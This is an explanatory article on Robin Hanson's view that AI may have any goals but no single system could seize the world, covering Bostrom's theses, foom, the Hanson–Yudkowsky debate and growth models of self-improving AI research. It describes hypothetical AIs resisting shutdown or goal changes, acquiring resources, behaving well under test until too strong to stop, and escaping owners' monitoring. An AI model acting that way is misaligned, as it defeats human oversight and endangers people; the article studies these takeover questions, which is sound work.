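# The view that AI could have any goals but no single AI could take over the world

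## What the position accepts and what it denies

Many researchers and philosophers argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could kill everyone or take permanent control of the world. They claim that such an AI might want things unconnected with human welfare, and that nobody could stop it. Some critics reject the first claim because they expect a very intelligent machine to be wise or kind. The economist Robin Hanson and a few others accept the first claim but reject the second. They expect AI to overtake people at nearly everything, but through many small steps by many competing organisations, with no single system ever able to overrule the rest. They therefore see little danger of a takeover. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) put the chance of the classic takeover scenario at much less than one percent.

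### Strange goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the part about motives its standard form, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such an AI could be a superb engineer and negotiator and use all of that skill to get the sand counted.

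The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds that giving an AI a particular goal might still be hard in practice. He also allows for odd exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so does not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with moral facts, even ones that every fully rational agent would see and act on, because an AI could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to see them.

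Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains why even a machine whose goal is to count sand could be dangerous. The thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different agents will pursue them. The machine has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't count sand if someone switches it off. It has similar reasons to stop people from changing its goal, to become more intelligent, and to acquire resources. These reasons could remain after it finishes counting, since more computers would let it check the total again.

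Bostrom qualified this in 2012 by noting that the reasons to acquire resources without limit apply most clearly to a singleton, his term for an agent with no serious rivals. Among agents of similar power, he wrote, acquiring more may not be worthwhile, and we do not fully understand the strategic complications. So even then, the inference from an AI having strange goals to its seizing the world depended on how evenly power was spread.

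### Takeoff, foom and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought these ideas to a wide audience, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. The researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book, and her notes in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) give the equation behind Bostrom's reasoning:

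rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain takes. Bostrom expected the effort to rise as AI reached human level, because success would attract money and people. Later, at a point he called the crossover, the system would be doing most of the work of improving itself. Each gain in intelligence would then add to the effort behind the next, and growth would keep accelerating unless recalcitrance rose to match. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

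Grace found this case weak. She pointed out that projects often attract more effort without coming close to supplying more useful input to their own work than the rest of the world does. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Its own staff would benefit, but they might spend only 0.5% of their hours searching. The change would save about 0.05% of their working time, so the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast, and this feedback loop is far too weak to produce an explosion.

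Foom is a narrower idea than fast takeoff. It means a local intelligence explosion, in which one initially small AI project quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined. Hanson described the typical story in a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In it, a small team finds a big innovation in the design of its system. The improved system helps the team find several more, while everyone else, including other AI teams, improves much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than the whole outside world at some key task, such as stealing resources or innovating, and in effect it takes over.

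Hanson accepts that growth could be rapid, but he disputes that the explosion in this story would stay local. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Again* (2023), he expected it to go through a transition sometime in the next few centuries that would last roughly a decade, after which it might double every few months. Though very fast, this change would still be gradual in the sense that matters to Hanson, because large parts of the world would speed up together and no one part would leave the others behind.

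A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Foom is one way to get such a lead, but a government that already has a large share of the world's resources might get one with a much less dramatic jump. This distinction came up when readers discussing *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 with its few atomic bombs. Grace thought it plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that no small group could easily have done the same.

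### The argument for catastrophe and the step in dispute

Bostrom did not lay out his argument formally. The philosopher John Danaher did it for him on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), and in slightly shortened form the steps are these:

1. The first superintelligence could, because it is first, obtain a decisive strategic advantage and shape the future of all life that started on Earth.
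2. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (orthogonality).
3. A superintelligence would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit (instrumental convergence).
4. So the first superintelligence could have the power to shape the future, goals alien to ours, and a reason to take everything it can.
5. Human bodies consist of useful resources, and people depend on many more.
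6. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

Hanson and those who agree with him reject step 1, which Danaher calls the first mover thesis. In his 2017 argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Gregor Betz also treats power as a separate premise, which he labels "Superpower". One can therefore drop it and keep orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

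Denying that a single AI could take over the world also makes a well-known problem with testing less serious. An AI with bad goals might behave well under test and turn on people only when it was too strong to stop. Danaher notes that if we take this possibility seriously, no amount of good behaviour can rule it out. But the plan works only if the AI eventually becomes too strong to stop, and an AI with many equally capable rivals, some of them working for people who want to catch it, might wait indefinitely for that to happen.

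However, not every current version of the argument involves a first mover. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case as staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now make it. Its key points are that AI will not stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such systems would be lethally dangerous. None of these points involves a lead over other AI developers. Several superintelligent systems with wrong goals, none dominant alone, could together displace human control (a collective takeover). To answer this version, a sceptic who denies that a single AI would win must also explain why a world full of very capable AIs would be safe for people.

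### The four claims

The full position therefore needs four claims:

1. An AI may want anything.
2. Returns to cognition do not let one project outgrow the rest of the world. (Returns to cognition are how much further capability comes from a given amount of extra thinking, by people or machines.)
3. Leads between developers stay too small to decide a conflict.
4. Law, trade and rivalry still bind AIs that are more capable than people.

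The first claim does nothing to lower the estimate of risk. To see why, it helps to split the probability of a takeover in two:

P(takeover) = P(some AI is able to take over) × P(it tries, given that it is able)

Orthogonality affects only the last factor, the chance that an AI would try to take over. If anything, it raises that chance, because it means we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine being too good to try. The low estimate therefore has to come from the other three claims. If claims 2 and 3 are right, the chance that any single AI is able to take over is tiny. Claim 4 is needed to cover AIs acting together. It lowers both factors, since an AI that expects punishment or the loss of valuable trade also has less reason to try.

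If one of these claims is false, others are more likely to be false too. If one small project did outgrow everyone else, the restraints in claim 4 would probably fail. Hanson conceded in his 2017 post that law, competition, social norms and politics might not restrain such a system. The position also needs claim 3 because a project could win a conflict without outgrowing the world, for example through a temporary lead in one kind of weapon.

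Hanson relies on claims about motives as well as power. He grants that AIs with alien goals are possible, but in his 2023 Quillette essay he expected companies and their customers to choose, roughly, the values that AIs act on. He also expected AIs to think and act roughly like people so as to fit into jobs that people now do. The scenario he gave a less than one percent chance also requires the AI's goals to change radically while it grows, so his low figure seems to depend partly on his expectations about motives. A reader who accepts orthogonality and doubts that training reliably gives AIs the goals their makers intend should not adopt the figure unchanged, even if Hanson is right about everything else.

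Hanson's low estimate applies to a sudden conquest by one system, which he considers very improbable, and is not a forecast that people will stay in charge. He thinks that AIs may gradually come to hold most wealth and run most of civilisation, and he allows that a coalition of many AIs and their allies could seize human property, after which most people might die. He treats this as a danger that exists with or without AI. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, reports him as predicting that artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth, with rulers unlikely to be very similar to us. Some readers will find the future he expects nearly as unwelcome as a sudden conquest.

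### Who holds which claims

The debate began in 2008, when Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued over foom on the blog they then shared. The exchange was later published as a book under both their names, along with a live debate from 2011. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the book assumed what he doubted, and asked what would let one small project innovate faster than the whole world. He restated the case in 2017, and twice more in 2023 after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. Formal economic models bearing on the dispute came later. In 2025, Charles Jones modeled how much to spend on AI risk, and in February 2026 he and Christopher Tonetti presented a model of automation at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series.

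Of these writers, only Hanson defends all four claims at length, though others hold parts of the position. In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan agrees that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places at once, but he doubts that it would come at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took up much of the gradualist case in 2018. As Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which would give people some warning. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, far too high to support an estimate like Hanson's.

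Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Hanson accepts most of that picture but disputes what would follow from it. Evidence that AI is becoming superhuman would therefore count against Narayanan and Kapoor much more directly than against him.

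Growth economists are easy to misclassify. Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that tasks machines cannot yet do will hold back the economy for a long time. In August 2026, the Conversable Economist blog summarised his conclusion as modest growth effects for a decade or two, even with very rapid progress in AI. This lends some support to claim 2, but it does not mean that Jones holds the low estimate. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk could be justified in most of the cases he modelled, even if future generations were given no value. His starting point was Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He noted that many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at least that high.

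Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the obstacles which delay the benefits may bring the harms forward. If an economy is a chain of tasks that all depend on one another, an attacker who breaks one link, say by hacking the financial system, can do great damage long before AI has automated the rest. In the version that the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* printed in summer 2026, Jones writes that catastrophic possibilities deserve to be taken seriously. (Anthropic, the AI company, approached him about a job once that article was in proof, and he went on leave from Stanford to work there from 30 June 2026.)

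Other economists disagree with parts of the position more openly. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports Anton Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a large growth explosion within three years. Hanson also expects explosive growth eventually, so this would contradict him only if the growth stayed inside one company. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) comes closer to challenging claims 3 and 4 directly. Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, fears that AI could concentrate global power enough to undermine vital political institutions, which Hanson counts on, among other things, to keep powerful organisations in check.

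## Why Hanson thinks one project cannot outgrow the world

Hanson gave his main reasons for rejecting foom in his 2014 blog post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His case depends on what intelligence is and how people and machines gain more of it.

### Minds as collections of modules

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. A system that becomes superb at one task therefore becomes only slightly more intelligent, and it must improve at a great many to become much more intelligent.

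Hanson pictures a brain as a large collection of modules, parts that evolution has refined for particular jobs. Most tasks use many modules at once. This lets him explain why some people do better than others at almost everything without treating intelligence as a single quantity that could be turned up. If a mind has 100 modules, the quality of each varies independently from person to person, and every task uses 50 of them picked at random, then any two tasks will share about 25 modules, half of what each one uses. People's scores on the two tasks will have a correlation of about 0.5, so some people will seem generally clever even though they have no general module.

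He thinks software works in a similar way. Over seventy years, programmers have built libraries of software modules, and they make progress by improving modules, adding new ones and finding new ways to combine them. Much of this work is dull. Software tends to break when its setting changes, so programmers often write near-copies of existing code for slightly different settings. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets buyers build on the improvement.

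Innovation is a mental task that relies on many modules. Hanson infers that a system able to innovate well in many fields would need thousands of good modules, and that a system far better at this than everyone else would need thousands of far better ones. He doubts that a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could come up with so many improvements. He thinks there is no single part of intelligence that a project could improve to make everything else better.

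He illustrates this with someone in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith who builds an industry in his workshop and then terrifies the town with it. But industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to run it. Hanson thinks people who imagine one project inventing superintelligence make the same mistake. The comparison can't prove his view, since an opponent could answer that intelligence is more like the atomic bomb, which one project did build.

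Hanson's evidence comes partly from his nine years as an AI researcher, ending in the mid-1990s, when he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he added evidence about innovation in general. A few papers get far more citations than the rest, but they account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every field. He also recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps in speed or efficiency made up only a small part of the total gain. This evidence doesn't rule out a much larger jump, but anyone who expects one should explain where it would come from.

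### Fast growth everywhere and fast growth in one place

Hanson's main question for Bostrom was how a small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying as hard as it can. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom drew a curve for the project's ability rising past two flat lines, one for a single person with today's tools and one for humanity as a whole. Hanson objected that flat lines leave out the progress everyone else makes in the meantime. The lines are flat because Bostrom defined them by present abilities, so a project could cross the upper one and still be less capable than the rest of the world at that time.

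Some arithmetic shows how large the difference in growth would have to be. Let R be the project's capability divided by that of the rest of the world. If the project grows at rate g and the rest of the world at rate h, then after time t

R(t) = R(0) × e^((g − h)t)

How fast a project gains on the rest of the world depends only on the difference between their growth rates. A project that starts with a ten-thousandth of the rest of the world's capability must double its relative size about 13 times to draw level. To do so in four weeks, it would have to double its relative size roughly every two days. If both the project and the rest of the world began to double every month, growth would be explosive, but the project's relative size would not change.

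This is why Hanson can accept a global explosion while denying a local one. Better software may well make it easier to write still better software, and may speed up hardware design. But if these effects are nearly as strong outside the project as inside it, they give the project little advantage. To benefit more than others, the project would have to keep its discoveries to itself, and Hanson notes that it would then lose the revenue it could have used to grow.

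Secrecy may hold a project back less than Hanson suggests. A company can earn revenue by selling the use of an AI model without revealing how it built the model. But this also makes its customers more productive, and some of them may be building rival systems.

Hanson allows that sudden local gains could happen in some cases. One involves brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer simulations of scanned human brains. An emulation that almost works isn't much use, so the last step that makes it work could suddenly be worth a great deal. In 2017 he also said that foom could happen if a system grew past some threshold and then had abilities out of proportion to its size, but he did not say that he expected this.

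One reader of the 2014 post objected that a single new idea can change what existing resources do, without thousands of new parts. The reader's examples included Malcolm McLean, who reorganised shipping around a metal box when the ships, trucks and ports already existed. This is a fair objection to the claim that large gains always need many inventions. But a big idea leads to a local explosion only if others can't copy it in time. Other companies could use the same kind of box, and McLean did not take over world trade.

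### Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion

Yudkowsky expected foom to take weeks or hours and thought the resulting AI could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. In their 2011 debate, he and Hanson often spoke of "a brain in a box in a basement", meaning a system that a few people could build without much equipment.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Hanson mainly because an AI can work on its own mind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that the quantity to estimate is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using what it has to develop better algorithms or more and faster hardware. He considered past economic growth a poor guide to this return because human inventors have improved almost everything except their own brains. A modern engineer has far better tools than a medieval one but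 much the same brain. Hanson's evidence from citations and locomotives also comes from a time when inventors' brains stayed the same. An AI that improves itself could start the feedback loop that Bostrom later described, and the loop doesn't die out if every gain leads to another at least as large.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that the returns could be high. The genetic changes that separate people from other apes are small, yet only people build spacecraft. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he thought size explained little of the difference in ability. Evolution can change an organ's size quickly under strong selection pressure, so he argued that humans would probably have evolved much faster if all they had needed was a larger copy of an early hominid's brain. He concluded that most of the difference must lie in the brain's algorithms,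 and that a few improvements in design had produced an enormous gain in ability.

Hanson gives most of the credit to what he calls content, the knowledge and habits that people have accumulated and passed on. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that other animals have had millions of years longer than people to develop, yet cannot compete with people because they lack the human design. Hanson then asked the audience to imagine people with better-designed brains living alone in a forest. He expected ordinary people with a civilisation behind them to outcompete the forest dwellers.

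Later books on human evolution give Hanson some support. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich argues that people stand out mainly because they are good at learning from one another. In *The Human Advantage*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel finds that large primates have brains close to the largest they can feed, since getting enough calories can take more than eight hours a day. Her finding weakens Yudkowsky's inference from the slow growth of hominid brains, because a shortage of food could have kept brains small even if a bigger brain of the same design would have been much more capable.

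However, in Hanson's own account, a small change once had a very large effect. He says that human modules differ only modestly from those of other primates, but that the difference was enough for culture to accumulate, which let people overtake every other primate. He could reply that this accumulation took a very long time and involved a whole species, but an AI that could already read everything people have written would not have to repeat it.

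Yudkowsky also answered the point that discoveries spread. In 2008, AI researchers were working with many incompatible designs, and he pointed out that a program can alter its own code far more easily than it can sell the alteration to a program written differently. He expected that even two AIs of the same design would form different concepts when each first saw an apple, so neither could use what the other had learned. Improvements would therefore tend not to spread.

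Finally, he thought the project could be small. He guessed that about ten deep insights, and perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of the time from a superhuman one. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. In 2006, his own organisation was asking for money to build a self-improving AI. Hanson, by contrast, thought that powerful design insights were rare and that most useful tools need thousands of small ones from a large community.

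### How their predictions turned out

In 2023, a contributor to the forum LessWrong searched the published debate and its supplements, about 700 pages, for predictions that later events could settle. For each one, the contributor asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by what happened. Five predictions seemed fairly clear.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to the outcome |
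|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before brain emulations? | Probably | Slightly less likely than not | Yudkowsky |
| Can different AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
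| Does progress depend on large amounts of computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |

The contributor concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but allowed that other weightings could produce a tie. Counting wins isn't very informative, because some of the questions, such as whether ems come first, have little bearing on whether an AI project could outgrow the world. Hanson did better on the questions about sharing and computing power, which bear on it directly.

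The result on computing power was the clearest. Many people date the current era of AI to 2012, when the creators of an image-recognition network called AlexNet ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger than before. For the next eight years, the computing power used in large AI training runs doubled about every six months. This would have been very surprising to someone who expected a brain in a box in a basement. Some readers replied that people in 2008 could have got much further on the hardware they had if they had been given the later research papers. That may be true, but nobody found those methods without the newer hardware, and a small project would need some reason to expect better luck.

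AI researchers have largely settled on one kind of design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images alike. They also routinely adapt a network that one group has trained for use in another system. Some commenters disputed part of this, noting that merging two language models usually works only if both started from the same early training, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Their objection applies to sharing what models have learned, not to sharing better methods. Better methods can spread widely if their discoverers publish them or if other people find them independently. If companies keep their methods secret, it matters less that rivals could use them.

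Hanson's mistake about Cyc deserves more weight than its single row suggests, because he admired the project for reasons close to his argument against foom. If a mind is a mass of particular knowledge and skills, it makes sense to start putting the knowledge in. By 2011 he conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. AI systems did turn out to need an enormous amount of content, but they got it from training rather than from people entering it fact by fact.

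### What general models did to the module argument

Developers now train one large network on a vast amount of text, and it can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. They don't write a separate module for each skill. Making the network bigger and training it more tends to improve most of these skills at once.

This undermines a step in Hanson's argument. He reasoned that because intelligence consists of many modules, increasing it must take many separate improvements. A trained network may contain thousands of specialised parts, but one training process improves them all. A better training method is therefore very like the single way to improve intelligence that Hanson said did not exist. In 2019 he still thought the key to intelligence was having many tools, none of them fully general, but that now looks much less plausible as a description of how people make AI more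 capable.

Yudkowsky has claimed this as a success, saying that Hanson didn't think something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, should exist. But the LessWrong contributor could not find a clear prediction in the debate that simple designs would generalise so well. Yudkowsky had instead predicted that an AI able to match people at a job like biological research could also learn many other jobs. He didn't foresee the method either. Clara Collier points out in *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, that he was sceptical of neural networks for years and has since called this a mistake.

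The same models also count against Yudkowsky's picture of a small project, because they need huge amounts of computing power and learn from a large part of everything people have written, which is content in Hanson's sense. Yudkowsky's best evidence for his view was AlphaGo Zero, which reached a superhuman level at the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. Later programs for video games, which are more like the real world than Go is, gave mixed evidence. The AI lab DeepMind's program for StarCraft II first learned from human games, but OpenAI's program for Dota 2 learned from scratch by playing against itself.

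It is harder to say whether the progress came from a few insights or many. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. Critics answered that the main difference was more computing power, along with the engineering needed to use it. Either way, the improvement was expensive, so Hanson seems to have been right that a tiny project could not do this, but wrong that the gains would have to come skill by skill.

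This matters because the projects people now worry about aren't tiny. Hanson's 2014 question was about a team with a negligible fraction of the world's resources. A company with a large share of the world's AI hardware starts with a much larger R(0) in the equation above, so a smaller difference in growth rates would be enough. Hanson can still ask why the company would grow faster than its rivals, but he can no longer rely on the company having to fix thousands of modules one by one.

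Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) write in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that the best AI agents for many applications are now teams of models that divide the work. They suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. If they are right, intelligence would be spread over many parts, as Hanson expected, but power might still be concentrated, since a single company could own and run all the parts.

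Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance. He was especially interested in evidence of important design differences between the brains of humans and other primates. He agreed that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. Training at scale is a reasonable candidate for such an innovation, but its benefits have arrived fairly smoothly. Collier notes that AI progress has followed predictable scaling laws, which relate performance to the resources put into training.

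In the same interview, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. That now looks far too long, but AI could arrive much sooner than he expected without being concentrated in one project.

Hanson's later statements show little sign that he has moved towards believing in foom. In *AI is Acceleration*, a more recent blog post, he treats current disputes over AI, such as how to divide credit between a tool's makers and its users, as old questions that new technology has reopened. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, he stressed the danger that civilisation is losing its ability to adapt. He expects that, without a radical change of course, the present world order will collapse and something more adaptive will replace it.

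### What "much less than one percent" depends on

Hanson made his 2023 estimate after asking his 77,000 Twitter followers what they feared most about AI. Most of those who answered chose foom. He then listed what the scenario requires, which comes to roughly this:

- An AI that is trying to improve itself finds a way to do so that is far faster than any earlier method.
- The method works across a very wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude of improvement.
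- One project keeps this powerful technology secret for a long time.
- The AI becomes an agent that acts to achieve its own goals, and is no longer a tool that others control.
- Its goals change radically as it grows.
- Its owners fail to notice, although they test and monitor it heavily.

In a blog post that year, he added that the system would have to be extremely good at coordinating its enormous internal workings. Given experience with related systems, he thought each of these conditions was unlikely, and all of them together very unlikely.

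The speed of the method, its breadth, its secrecy and the coordination problem all bear on whether an AI could obtain a decisive strategic advantage. The other items concern goals and oversight, so Hanson's figure leaves out any AI that could take over the world but remains a tool, keeps the goals its makers gave it, or has owners who correct it in time. The figure is therefore lower than his estimate that some AI will gain a decisive advantage, though he doesn't give separate numbers that would show by how much. (The items also overlap, since an AI good at improving itself might make gains that are both sudden and broad.)

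The assumptions about goals and oversight look less unlikely now than when Hanson wrote. In 2023 he remarked that the chatbots of the time were especially unlike self-improving agents with hidden intentions. But Collier observes that every major AI lab is explicitly trying to build systems that can form goals and carry out long plans. A takeover story therefore no longer has to assume that a tool unexpectedly turns into an agent.

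A radical change of goals may not be necessary either. Yudkowsky's early argument did involve one, because he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand and that the values they gave it would become distorted as it rewrote itself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put more weight on the fact that developers now grow AIs through training and cannot write in the values they want. An AI could then have the wrong goals from the start. Hanson's item fits the older argument better, so a low probability for it gives little reassurance about the newer one.

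Critics on LessWrong doubted that owners would notice an AI's early growth. They pointed to two serious flaws in widely used software, Heartbleed, which went undetected for about two years, and Log4Shell, which went undetected for about seven. They added that developers often don't know what a new model can do until well after they have trained it. Hanson replied that his critics were assuming their conclusion, because they used a dominant AI's superior intelligence to explain why its owners missed the growth that made it dominant. This is a good answer to someone who imagines a young AI outwitting everybody, but it doesn't deal with owners who overlook something that nobody is hiding, or who notice a problem and carry on because the product makes money.

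*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from a long-standing supporter of Yudkowsky's view, disputes that past experience is the right place to start. To judge whether a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York would kill everyone on Earth, it argues, one would study the effects of such an explosion, and the history of economic growth would not help. Hanson answered that his critic offered no other way to estimate the rates in question and appealed only to uncertainty. He has a point, because scientists understand bombs much better than anyone understands an AI that improves itself. But if nobody understands self-improving AI well, that is also a reason to hesitate before putting the chance of disaster much below one percent.

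### Whether the argument for doom still needs a fast takeoff

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* revived the question of how much the case for catastrophe depends on the kind of explosion that Hanson rejects. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, are extremely pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, saying that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AIs to have the goals that people intend. The book argues that people should not be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies use tens of thousands of chips for their largest training runs.

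Collier, who shares the worry about superintelligence, argues that the book relies on a fast takeoff without defending the idea, which gets two sentences in the introduction. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will get only one try at the real test, and so can't learn from its mistakes as engineers usually do. In Collier's view, this makes sense only if superintelligent AI will be so different from existing systems that studying them teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if it's fairly fast, people can learn from each system before they face the next.

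Replying to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said he does not think his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. Collier disagreed. If there is no radical break, she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

Each of them seems partly right. However slowly AI improves, at some point a system or group of systems may, for the first time, be able to defeat humanity if it tried. People can't safely rehearse that moment, because good behaviour under test doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards, so there could be only one real test even in a gradual takeoff. But the speed of progress affects how well people can prepare. If the systems just before that point are very similar to the dangerous one, researchers can study them, catch some of them misbehaving and improve their methods. A gradual takeoff could therefore still end in catastrophe,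 but it's difficult to be nearly certain that it would.

Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI still think AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. They point out that AIs for board games and protein structure prediction spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Collier gives a counterexample from more general systems. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but by 2025 it had already spent several years there. Neither comparison settles whether an explosion would be local, because one AI can pass people very quickly at a task while other AIs are only slightly behind it.

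Hanson wrote in 2017 that foom is one of two main reasons for society as a whole to worry about AI risk now. The other is a wish to keep all future generations under the present generation's control. Many of the researchers Collier describes worry for a third reason. They doubt that one AI will suddenly outgrow everyone, but they think increasingly capable AIs, working throughout the economy and the armed forces, stand a real chance of taking over.

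## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

In 2013 Yudkowsky named the return on cognitive reinvestment as the quantity to estimate, but nobody then had data on machines that did research. AI companies now use their own systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation, so economists have begun to estimate how strong this feedback is. They mostly study the case where AI progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This case is awkward for Hanson because it is the most plausible way for one project to pull ahead of everyone else. A company can change its software in private, and much faster than anyone can build a new chip factory, which takes years and needs many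 suppliers.

### The idea-production equation

Most of these models start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI it reads:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI technology, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

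The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, captures duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort speeds up progress by only about 52%, because some of the extra researchers work on the same ideas. The exponent β captures ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A slows growth by about 24% unless research effort increases. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has also required more and more research in other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors.

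While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does it, R depends on A as well. An improvement that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs will let the same chips run twice as many of them. If R rises in step with A on fixed hardware, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress then accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. Ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, take just under three years, and the eleventh takes six weeks. If λ is 0.3 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so ten doublings take seven years and the eleventh takes another year.

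Taken literally, the accelerating case makes A infinite in less than four years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He compares the equation to models of exponential growth, which often describe the start of a process well but fail when the process runs into a limit. He also notes that the equation leaves out the time it takes for one AI system to help build a better one. If that time can't shrink towards zero, A can still grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite at a particular date. Training a new system can take months, so this limit might matter early.

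Eth and Davidson combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In the example above, r is 1.5 in the accelerating case and 0.75 in the other. If r is above 1, each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling takes less than twice as much research, so the doublings speed up. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

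Progress that eventually fizzles could still be dramatic for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case where AI has just become able to do all AI research and software is initially doubling in a month. Even with r = 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. They thought this was roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in the best systems of early 2025, which came from both hardware and software. But the 30-fold improvement would start from AI that already matched human researchers.

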